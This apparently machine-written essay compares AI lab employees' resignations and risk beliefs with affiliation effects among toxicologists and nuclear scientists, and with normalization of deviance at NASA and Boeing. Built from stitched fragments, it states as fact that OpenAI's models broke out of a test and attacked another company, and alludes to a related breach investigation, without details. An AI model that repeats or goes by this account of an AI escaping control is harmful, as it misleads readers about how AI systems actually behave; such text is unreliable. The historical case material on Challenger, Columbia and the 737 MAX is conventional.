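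Departures in February 2026 followed a similar pattern. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left after writing that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT because she feared the company would be tempted to break its promises about how it would use people's private conversations. Tech Brew (2026) reports that two of xAI's co-founders left the same week with friendly farewells, and that half of the founding team had then gone.

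When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of irresponsibly racing towards self-improving AI. Most of his evidence was testimony about how colleagues thought and what they said in private. Outsiders can't easily check this, so the replies from people still at Anthropic were unusually important.

Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Nolan compares this with an earlier survey by Katja Grace's group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Those questions set no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so he is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests.

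Hubinger's support confirms that Coxon accurately described the beliefs of some senior colleagues. It is much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct, because they worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about what to do, since Hubinger stayed at the company.

David Robinson offered the most specific evidence. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led transparency work on its safety team, helped write its policy on catastrophic risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In his October essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he argued that the company still relied on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared. He wrote that this had worked for early chatbots, but that the failures would grow as models became more capable, and that "the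 time for trial and error is over," as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

He supported this by citing the alarm that took two and a half hours to stop a training run. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or preventing a nuclear meltdown or financial collapse. An investigator could check both claims. The second depends on whom he met in a company of several thousand, but someone who oversaw a dozen safety reports would probably have come across such people if they had much influence over launches. He wanted companies to learn from those industries and, before building much stronger models, to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

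OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It told Bloomberg it was also tightening the security of its test systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. These improvements are relevant, but OpenAI's general assurance doesn't address Robinson's point about experience.

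Some readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That would help people judge how much Robinson gave up, but it wouldn't change the evidence about the alarm.

### Why departures reveal little about those who stay

If the most worried employees leave, the average opinion inside the company becomes less worried. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 800 put it at 5%, an average of 10%. If 100 of the worried employees leave, the average among the remaining 900 is

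(100 × 30% + 800 × 5%) / 900 = 7.8%.

If the company replaces the employees who left with 100 people who put the risk at 5%, the average estimate falls to 7.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Newspapers have been reporting a wave of resignations by frightened employees, so outsiders probably think that concern inside the company is rising.

The departures could affect debate within the company more than they affect the average. If only the people who put the risk at 30% would ever object to a launch, a random meeting of ten employees had an 89% chance of including at least one potential objector before the departures. Afterwards, without any new recruits, the chance is 69%. The railway's managers also lost their likely critics when their most demanding customers switched to lorries.

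Outsiders also can't use resignations to work out how many employees are worried. If ten people at a company of 5,000 resign and publicly warn of catastrophe, there could be 200 employees who share their fear (4% of the staff), of whom one in 20 resigned, or 2,000 (40%), of whom one in 200 resigned. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often worried employees leave and say why, which depends on money, family, visas and job prospects as well as fear.

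Public departures are a small part of total turnover. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At OpenAI, that would mean losing about 18% of staff each year, or around 800 people from a company of 4,500. This figure is rough because the company has grown so fast, but the number of people who publish a warning each year is tiny by comparison.

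Most of the others probably left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, exhaustion or a start-up of their own. Some may have left because they were frightened, without saying so. If only one in 20 of the 800 did, that would be 40 people, several times the number of resignation letters that reach the press. OpenAI's exit agreements make the silence of people who left the company before mid-2024 even harder to interpret.

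A safety team can shrink much faster than the company around it. In August 2024 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the company had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He thought the others had given up individually rather than agreed to leave together. His estimate depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. If he was about right, nearly half of the people most likely to raise an alarm had left within months. Surveys of the team before and after the departures would have covered two rather different groups.

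Audience size is no better a guide. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's very similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about one million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Sharma had led a team at Anthropic, where Coxon had worked for four months.

Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning drew a larger audience than Sharma's mainly because of timing, since by September most Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. He also points to the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. Because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make his warning more credible than Sharma's.

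### Staying to influence decisions or leaving to warn the public

Robinson had concluded that pressure for safety could come only from outside the company. As recently as 10 September, he was advertising for someone to edit OpenAI's safety publications, according to 新智元. An outsider judging by his public posts would have thought he was content there.

Staying is most valuable for people whose job lets them affect decisions. Korbak could help METR investigate the breach because he worked at OpenAI and understood its systems. Balesni could discuss monitorability with board members and executives. If a worried researcher leaves, the lab may also replace them with someone who isn't worried.

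But employees can easily believe they have influence, and it is hard to test whether they do. James Thomson worked on Asia policy for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and left the government in 1966. In a 1968 Atlantic essay on the Vietnam War, he described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials who doubted the war let one decision pass to keep their influence for a more important one, then did the same the next time. Gladstone AI's interviewers heard similar reasoning from lab employees who feared they would lose their say in later decisions if they went public.

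Hirschman also took up Thomson's observation that leaders can tame critics by giving them a recognised role. Bill Moyers, an aide to Johnson, had doubts about the bombing of North Vietnam, and Johnson greeted him at a meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what Moyers would say and could discount it in advance. Colleagues may likewise discount a safety researcher who objects at every launch meeting and never delays a launch.

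An employee can protect herself from this trap by deciding early what would make her leave. She might resolve to resign if the company releases a model that has failed one of her tests, or if she spends a year there without changing any important decision. Writing these conditions down and showing them to a friend would make them harder to relax later. It would also make any threat to resign more believable, which, if Hirschman is right, should give her objections more weight while she stays.

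Leaving lets people speak freely, and it sometimes gives a junior researcher political influence that few could have by staying. Within about two days of former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind the same legislation. The speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify in October as the council considered a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

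Someone thinking of resigning can't count on that response, though. Two warnings from the same company, seven months apart, drew audiences that differed about a hundredfold. Their knowledge will also go out of date, since a researcher who leaves in September hasn't seen the models that former colleagues are testing in December. Leaving makes most sense for someone with specific evidence that managers have already ignored. Staying is probably better for someone with a general fear and real authority over a safety test, as long as the test can still stop a launch.

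Some employees warn the public without resigning. Coxon urged lab researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving. Hubinger kept his access to Anthropic's models while saying publicly that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He had some protection, because he led a team and his chief executive had been giving similar warnings for years. A new engineer at a company whose leaders mock such fears would be taking a much bigger risk. Even an established researcher can misjudge how much his employer will tolerate. Korbak also stayed, but by his own account he lost his job because of how he talked to the investigators OpenAI had assigned him to help.

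## Do workers in other hazardous industries see less danger than outsiders do?

Usually they do. Scientists and managers in the chemical and nuclear industries tend to judge their industry's hazards to be smaller than academics do, and much smaller than the public does. Researchers call it an affiliation effect when experts' judgements of a risk differ according to who employs them. The best-known surveys date from the 1980s and 1990s, and they could not establish whether the job had changed anyone's mind. Frontier AI companies look like an exception because so many of their staff warn of extinction, but nobody has surveyed AI staff about catastrophe the way researchers surveyed toxicologists about chemicals.

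### Toxicologists and their employers

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, compared American toxicologists with the public. An abridged version of the same title by Neil (Kraus under another surname), Malmfors and Slovic lists the main samples as 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The public was far more afraid of chemicals, with about 40% saying they did everything they could to avoid them.

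Among the toxicologists, those in industry had a more benign view of chemicals than those in universities and government. They disagreed most about animal tests. Only 22% of industry toxicologists, compared with about half of the others, agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people.

Members of the same team repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 and Britain in 1994. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with that statement and with a more general one, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The Canadian figures come from *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and the British ones from Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*.

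| | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: cancer in animals means cancer in people | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada: animals predict human reactions in general | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Canada: cancer in animals means cancer in people | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain: animals predict human reactions in general | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| Britain: cancer in animals means cancer in people | 30% | 39% | 35% |

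The gap between industry and university respondents on the cancer statement was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The British survey had only about 116 respondents from industry and 82 from universities, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 points about one time in six. Slovic and colleagues found stronger evidence of differences on other questions.

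British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when a test found cancer. This is consistent with motivated reasoning, since a finding of cancer can end a product's sales, and it is the best evidence in these surveys that commercial interest affects judgement.

Toxicologists also have a respectable scientific reason to answer this way. About 86% of the British toxicologists thought animal studies overestimate cancer risks because some effects appear only at very high doses. Industry toxicologists did more product testing, so their doubts may reflect knowledge gained from seeing more of these false alarms.

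Other British answers suggest a selection effect. Academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in workplace chemicals, prescription drugs, alcohol and suntanning. Commercial interest could explain the first two gaps, but a chemical company gains nothing if its toxicologists think suntanning is safe. A simpler explanation is that people who worry less about hazards of every kind are more willing to work in industry.

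Women saw more risk than men and made up 38% of academic respondents but only 23% of those in industry. This can't explain much of the difference between the two groups. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, their larger share in universities would produce a gap of only 3 points.

### Politics, management and nuclear waste

For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (1986), Frances Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who protect workers from hazards such as fumes and dust. She asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. The question was scientifically unsettled, but 80% of those in industry thought thresholds exist, compared with 37% of those in government.

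Their answers also followed their politics. Among people who believed in thresholds, 63% had voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980, compared with 30% of those who didn't believe in them. Industry's scientists were mostly conservative. If companies attract conservatives, and conservatives are more sceptical of environmental dangers, the gap could appear even if the job changed nobody's views. Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but she couldn't tell whether people had brought their politics to the job or acquired them there.

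Her interviews are evidence against a crude version of the interest explanation. The industry scientists thought the danger was smaller than government scientists did, but very few wanted weaker environmental rules, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose.

In *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (1998), Mertz, Slovic and Purchase put similar questions to 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company. The managers saw less risk than British toxicologists as a whole and far less than the Canadian public. Their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government, but unlike those of academic toxicologists.

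If government toxicologists broadly agree with chemical executives, a company salary can't be the only reason people think chemicals are fairly safe. Experience of regulating or managing real products might be another reason, since academics have less of it. But 19 managers from one company are a very small sample, and people who thought the company's products were dangerous were probably less likely to reach its top jobs.

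In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) found the same pattern for nuclear waste in a much larger survey, of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who were business consultants or worked for federal organisations or private laboratories.

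This rules out one version of the knowledge explanation, in which employers differ only because they hire from different disciplines. It doesn't rule out selection within a discipline, because a physicist who fears nuclear waste can choose a university over a weapons laboratory. The difference between disciplines also doesn't show who is right, because a biologist knows more about what radiation does to cells and an engineer knows more about whether the container will leak.

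The scientists appear to be those described in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues on surveys in Colorado and New Mexico. About two-thirds of the scientists invited replied, a far higher response rate than most surveys of AI researchers get. About 28% of those who replied saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in transporting nuclear waste, compared with 65% of the public and 71% of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, paid for the research.

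### How much can selection do by itself?

In a later survey, *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) compared the views of 872 scientists at American national laboratories with those of 865 scientifically trained members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of nuclear programmes. They asked which of three models best describes how low doses of radiation cause cancer. In the threshold model, small doses do very little harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to dose. In the third, small doses are disproportionately harmful.

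Among the laboratory scientists, 70% chose the threshold model, compared with 48% of the Union's members. This 22-point gap is nearly as large as the one between American toxicologists in industry and those in universities. Much of it probably comes from selection, because people join the Union when they agree with it and draw no salary from it. Barke and colleagues expected peer influence and perhaps the organisations' interests to matter too, but their survey couldn't separate the three.

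They then asked which model the government should assume when it sets safety standards. About 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members chose a more cautious model than the one they thought most likely to be true. Almost nobody chose a less cautious one. The groups disagreed about the danger but were about equally willing to err on the side of safety. AI lab employees' support for audits in GovAI's survey may reflect the same caution.

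The influence of financial interests is easier to detect in published research. Lab Manager's *Public Health Researchers Paid by Industry or Military Are Less Likely to Report Risks* describes a review of 373 studies from 2012 on how exposure to various products affects health. As its title indicates, researchers with this funding were less likely to report risks. But sponsors may choose safer products to study, and researchers can publish findings that differ from what they believe.

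None of these studies followed people from one employer to the next to see whether their opinions changed.

### How weapons scientists stopped being afraid

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons and for years had feared dying in a nuclear war, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996). In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists who designed the weapons. His book about them, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996.

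Gusterson couldn't watch the secret work, so he shared houses with laboratory staff, ate in the cafeteria, went to local churches and asked each person he interviewed to introduce him to others. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, an interview with Dreifus (2002), he said he was surprised by how many of the scientists were liberals. Several had opposed the Vietnam War. One had left graduate school when physics jobs were scarce and decided against designing conventional weapons because they would actually kill people. The scientist thought nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war.

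The laboratory offered recruits excellent equipment, interesting physics and freedom from grant applications, so it didn't depend on finding people who loved bombs. But recruits did need to accept deterrence, or learn to, and anyone who found it monstrous presumably applied elsewhere.

Weapons designers gained confidence from nuclear tests. A senior designer might spend 18 months preparing for one, and if the bomb exploded with the force he had predicted, he had proof that he understood it. Gusterson thought this was how designers convinced themselves that they controlled the weapons and not the other way round. Younger scientists also learned the trade and earned their colleagues' respect through tests, so a designer's standing grew along with his confidence.

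According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), Gusterson found that this sense of mastery extended to the politics of nuclear war. A successful test seemed to confirm that deterrence was under control as well. But a test provides evidence about physics, not about how a frightened president would behave in a crisis, which was the danger the protesters outside the gates had in mind.

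The scientists knew exactly how destructive their weapons were, but they mostly talked about technical problems and mentioned the human victims only in passing. The reviewer, who had written his own book about a weapons facility, thought Gusterson was too reluctant to judge them. That is a fair complaint about the book's ethics, but it doesn't undermine Gusterson's account of how the scientists thought.

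Gusterson's own fear faded too. He told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and no longer had nightmares about nuclear war. He had arrived as an opponent and the laboratory didn't pay him, so neither selection nor salary can explain the change. Living among calm people probably contributed. But the Cold War ended during the same period, and nuclear war became less likely.

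Not everyone adapted. Three scientists told Gusterson how they felt when they watched a bomb explode above ground. One found it spectacular, and another had lasting misgivings. The third was so terrified that he wet himself, and he eventually gave up weapons work. His departure slightly raised the average comfort with the bomb among the remaining designers, just as resignations can lower the average level of worry among an AI company's staff.

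Opinions at the laboratory could also change with its circumstances. In an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson recalls that in the late 1980s Livermore insisted that testing was the only way to be sure old weapons still worked. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only staff member who publicly disagreed. In 1993, when a meeting with the energy secretary was going badly for the weapons laboratories, one of their directors offered to manage without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources.

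The government ended nuclear testing and paid for giant lasers and supercomputers, at an initial cost of $4.5 billion a year. Within a decade of insisting on tests, Livermore had built a consensus among its staff that it could do without them. Better simulations were a legitimate reason to reconsider, though some older designers never accepted that anything could replace a live test. But both the earlier position and the later one supported a large budget for the laboratory, so outsiders had reason to be wary of the staff's agreement each time.

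Designers at Livermore worked at some distance from the harm they might cause, but workers at the nuclear reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy faced radiation every day. The anthropologist Françoise Zonabend studied them for *The Nuclear Peninsula* (1993). They jokingly divided themselves into "kamikazes", who took risks to get a job done, and "rentiers", who guarded their permitted dose like savings. Both groups kept going to work, but the joke suggests they still thought about the danger, which a questionnaire that averaged their answers could easily miss.

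### Why AI companies look different

It would be very unusual for a chemical company's chief executive to warn of disaster as Dario Amodei does, or for more than a thousand chemical industry employees to sign a letter like *Pacing the Frontier*.

Part of the contrast comes from how the evidence was gathered. The British toxicologists answered a questionnaire sent to every member of their society, while most of the AI employees whose views are public volunteered them. Judging the chemical industry by its whistleblowers would have made its toxicologists seem very afraid. Some AI employees who have not spoken publicly may be as relaxed about risk as the chemical managers.

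The usual affiliation effect also seems to exist in AI research as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than other researchers to say the public was too worried. The exception may therefore be limited to a few frontier companies, or to certain people within them.

The best-supported explanation for the difference between AI labs and other hazardous industries is that some labs' founders were already worried about the technology. Anthropic began as a place for people worried about AI, and no chemical company has a comparable origin. Meta didn't start that way either, and a far smaller share of its staff signed the letter. The Union of Concerned Scientists also brought together people who already distrusted a technology, but Anthropic's staff build the technology they worry about.

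In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Paul Slovic argues that scientists' values influence their views most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Nobody has experience with superintelligence, so a company's choice of recruits could matter even more in AI than in toxicology. But recruitment can't explain why people who already worked in the field, such as Max Kaufmann and Matthew Rahtz, were shocked by its recent progress.

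Alarm may also persist because the worst danger has been forecast but not yet experienced. Suppose a chemical plant operator starts out thinking that the yearly chance of a serious accident is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After 20 years without one, she should put the probability that the yearly chance is 10% at only about 13%. Her calm is reasonable if the plant hasn't changed, but a run of lucky years can mislead people, as it did at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

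An AI researcher can't reassure himself in this way. If he is unsure whether people could control a superintelligent system, he learns very little from 20 quiet years with weaker systems, because he would expect those years to be quiet in either case.

Livermore's bomb designers don't fit this explanation, since nuclear war was also a forecast and they were calm about it. The difference may be that their bombs usually did what they predicted in tests, while OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company. Good AI test results can also reassure people, as they did Jan Leike, though he avoided the designers' mistake of extending his confidence to situations the tests didn't cover.

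A third possibility is that **danger makes the product look powerful**, as critics who describe the alarm as marketing have argued. Evidence that a solvent causes cancer only hurts its sales, but nuclear weapons have to be terrible to work as a deterrent, and AI may be similar in that its dangers suggest its power. That would help explain why AI companies tolerate alarming statements, but not why employees believe them.

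The bomb designers agreed with their critics that the weapons were terrible but disagreed about whether the weapons were in safe hands. Anthropic's staff and its critics are similarly divided over whether the company makes AI safer. This suggests looking for an affiliation effect at a frontier company in how far employees trust their employer with AI. Akerlof and Dickens's model of self-deception would also fit this pattern if faith in their own company comforts AI employees.

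The toxicologists' paired questions would be a good way to test for it. Researchers could ask employees of several AI companies, and independent evaluators, whether a type of safety test is generally reliable. They could then describe a bad result from that test and ask whether it means the model is dangerous, telling a random half of each company's staff that the model is their employer's and the other half that it is a rival's. If employees excused the result only when the model was their own company's, neither knowing more about the test nor being generally relaxed about risk could explain the difference.

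## How have other organisations come to accept known dangers?

NASA kept flying the space shuttle for four years after hot gas first damaged a seal in one of its boosters, and the people who reviewed each flight came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed. Frontier AI companies also have repeated incidents and tight schedules, but there is much less evidence that their staff have stopped treating the incidents as warnings.

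### The damaged seals

Each joint between segments of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, with the second as a backup for the first. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the pressure of ignition to close the joint, but a test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design in writing several times.

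In 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second O-ring in the space shuttle's booster joints was not a dependable backup. NASA's rules required one, so senior officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many of those involved still believed that the second ring would nearly always work.

A backup gives much less protection if the same fault can disable both it and the part it backs up. If each ring had a 1% chance of failing on any launch, and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 launches. If whatever made the first ring fail also disabled the second ring half the time, both would fail once in 200.

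Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. When more damage appeared in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% as grounds to keep flying, even though it now expected damage.

In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice what was thought to be the maximum, and never sealed. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, an official status for problems serious enough to stop a flight. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission he did so because he was asked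 to.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), soot had leaked past the first O-ring in two booster joints. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA not to launch below 53°F.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes what followed. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight and that NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company recommended launching. Nobody told the top officials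 responsible for the launch about the argument.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, had no figures to prove that the cold would make the seals fail. Someone on the call also pointed out that soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

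The managers had compared only the flights with damage. The full record was much more alarming. The joints between segments had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was

C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

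The higher pressure NASA began using in 1984 to test the joints for leaks may also have caused damage, because it could blow holes in the protective putty. But among the 15 flights after that change, damage was still more common in the cold, occurring on all four cold flights and two of the other 11. Choosing the temperature cut-off after an accident makes the link look somewhat stronger than it is. Even so, Thiokol and NASA had all the records they needed to make this comparison before the launch.

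### Did the managers break the rules?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers, at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Many readers of its report got the impression that managers had known the danger and gambled to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she began her research wanting a case study of misconduct, and that NASA's managers seemed to have broken their own rules. More than a year into it, she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. The commission had thought Mulloy's waivers were a way of ignoring the constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and approved an exception.

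Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. A safe flight made that decision a precedent for the next decision. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written some of the earlier assessments.

Vaughan thinks this lasted for years partly because the warnings were confusing. When a flight came back with damage, engineers would make a fix, and several flights without damage would then suggest that it had worked. Engineers also expected to balance safety against cost and schedule, since their training and their jobs had taught them to. And NASA's structure hid how serious the problem was, even from people who knew about it. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Vaughan calls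 this structural secrecy, because the information disappeared without anyone trying to conceal it.

Vaughan's account is most convincing for the years before the launch. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. She also found that, of the 15 working engineers on the call, the seven who opposed the launch testified at the commission's public hearings and those who favoured it did not.

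Some of her corrections are weaker. She faults the commission for reporting that Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had called the design unacceptable in 1977, when his memo said only that making "no change" would be unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the seals quotes that memo correctly, along with a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray, that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

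Managers who followed the rules may still have been affected by pressure. The rules let the manager of the booster project waive a constraint on his own boosters, so he could comply fully and still give the schedule too much weight. Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's whole approach, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

Both accounts are probably partly right. After approving so many flights with damaged seals, the engineers found it hard to explain why this one was different, and managers who wanted to launch had little patience with an uncertain argument. The difference between the accounts matters for prevention, because NASA could have solved its problem by replacing the managers if the commission's account were the whole story.

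### Columbia

NASA did replace them, and 17 years later it lost another shuttle. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how foam strikes, like O-ring erosion, had become routine over many flights. A few days after the accident, the shuttle's programme manager held up a piece of foam and dismissed it as a likely cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

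The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Funding depended on meeting deadlines, so managers kept launching the shuttle instead of stopping to study a problem it seemed to tolerate. Safety reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information.

NASA had made real changes after 1986. It kept better records of faults, let engineers attend every level of review and gave astronauts a say in launches. But its new safety office never got the direct authority the commission had recommended, and local safety offices still got their funding from the programmes they inspected. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other improvements.

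Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and the board drew on her book to compare the accidents, so its findings are not fully independent support for her theory. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) is largely about how her ideas reached policymakers. But the long history of foam strikes and how NASA funded safety are facts that don't depend on her theory. At a NASA lunch after the board reported, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

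### Feynman's two estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

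The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of those flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the engineers' figure had been correct, and about one in a million if management's had been.

Before Challenger, the shuttle's flight record gave little reason to prefer management's estimate of the risk to the engineers'. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if management was. Someone who started out thinking the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after all 24 flights. The damaged seals were much better evidence than the safe landings, and Feynman thought NASA had misread them. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded the seal rings only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman replied that a bridge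 has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, because the beam shouldn't crack at all.

The contrast between engineers and managers is less neat than it usually sounds. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
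| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers thought failure was about 33 times less likely than Marshall's engineers did. The difference seems to reflect which organisation they worked for. But Feynman relied on informal interviews and a few documents, so he couldn't show how common each opinion was. He also suspected that management's figure was partly for show. He quoted a NASA safety analysis for flying a plutonium power source, where a failure estimate of 1 in 100 could have been very awkward.

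Samuel Marks's impression is that senior AI staff are the most worried, which is the opposite of the pattern at NASA. One reason may be that the two comparisons concern different risks. NASA's managers were estimating the danger of a flight they were responsible for, while AI executives who talk about extinction are mostly describing the whole technology. Dario Amodei's 25%, for example, refers to AI as a whole, not to the chance that Anthropic's next model will cause a disaster. If someone asked executives and engineers how likely the next model was to escape and do serious damage, the executives might give lower estimates, as NASA's managers did. Some employees' complaints that executives are out of touch suggest this.

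### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Democratic majority staff on a House committee wrote the main congressional account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five themes of the committee's report. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, made faulty assumptions about design and performance, and had a culture of concealment. It also had too much influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The remaining theme, "conflicted representation", refers to Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

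In 2016 Boeing surveyed these employees about whether they had experienced undue pressure. The committee obtained the results and reported that 39% of respondents had perceived it. In answer to another question, 29% said they were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many gave in to the pressure, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But Boeing had a clear warning more than a year before the first crash. The FAA later sent the company two letters of investigation about possible pressure on these staff, according to Claims Journal (2020).

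The 737 MAX fits the commission's account of Challenger better than Vaughan's. The aircraft entered service only in 2017, so nobody could have been reassured by years of safe flights with a known fault, and the committee accused Boeing of hiding information. The five months between the crashes are a better example of accepting a known danger. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

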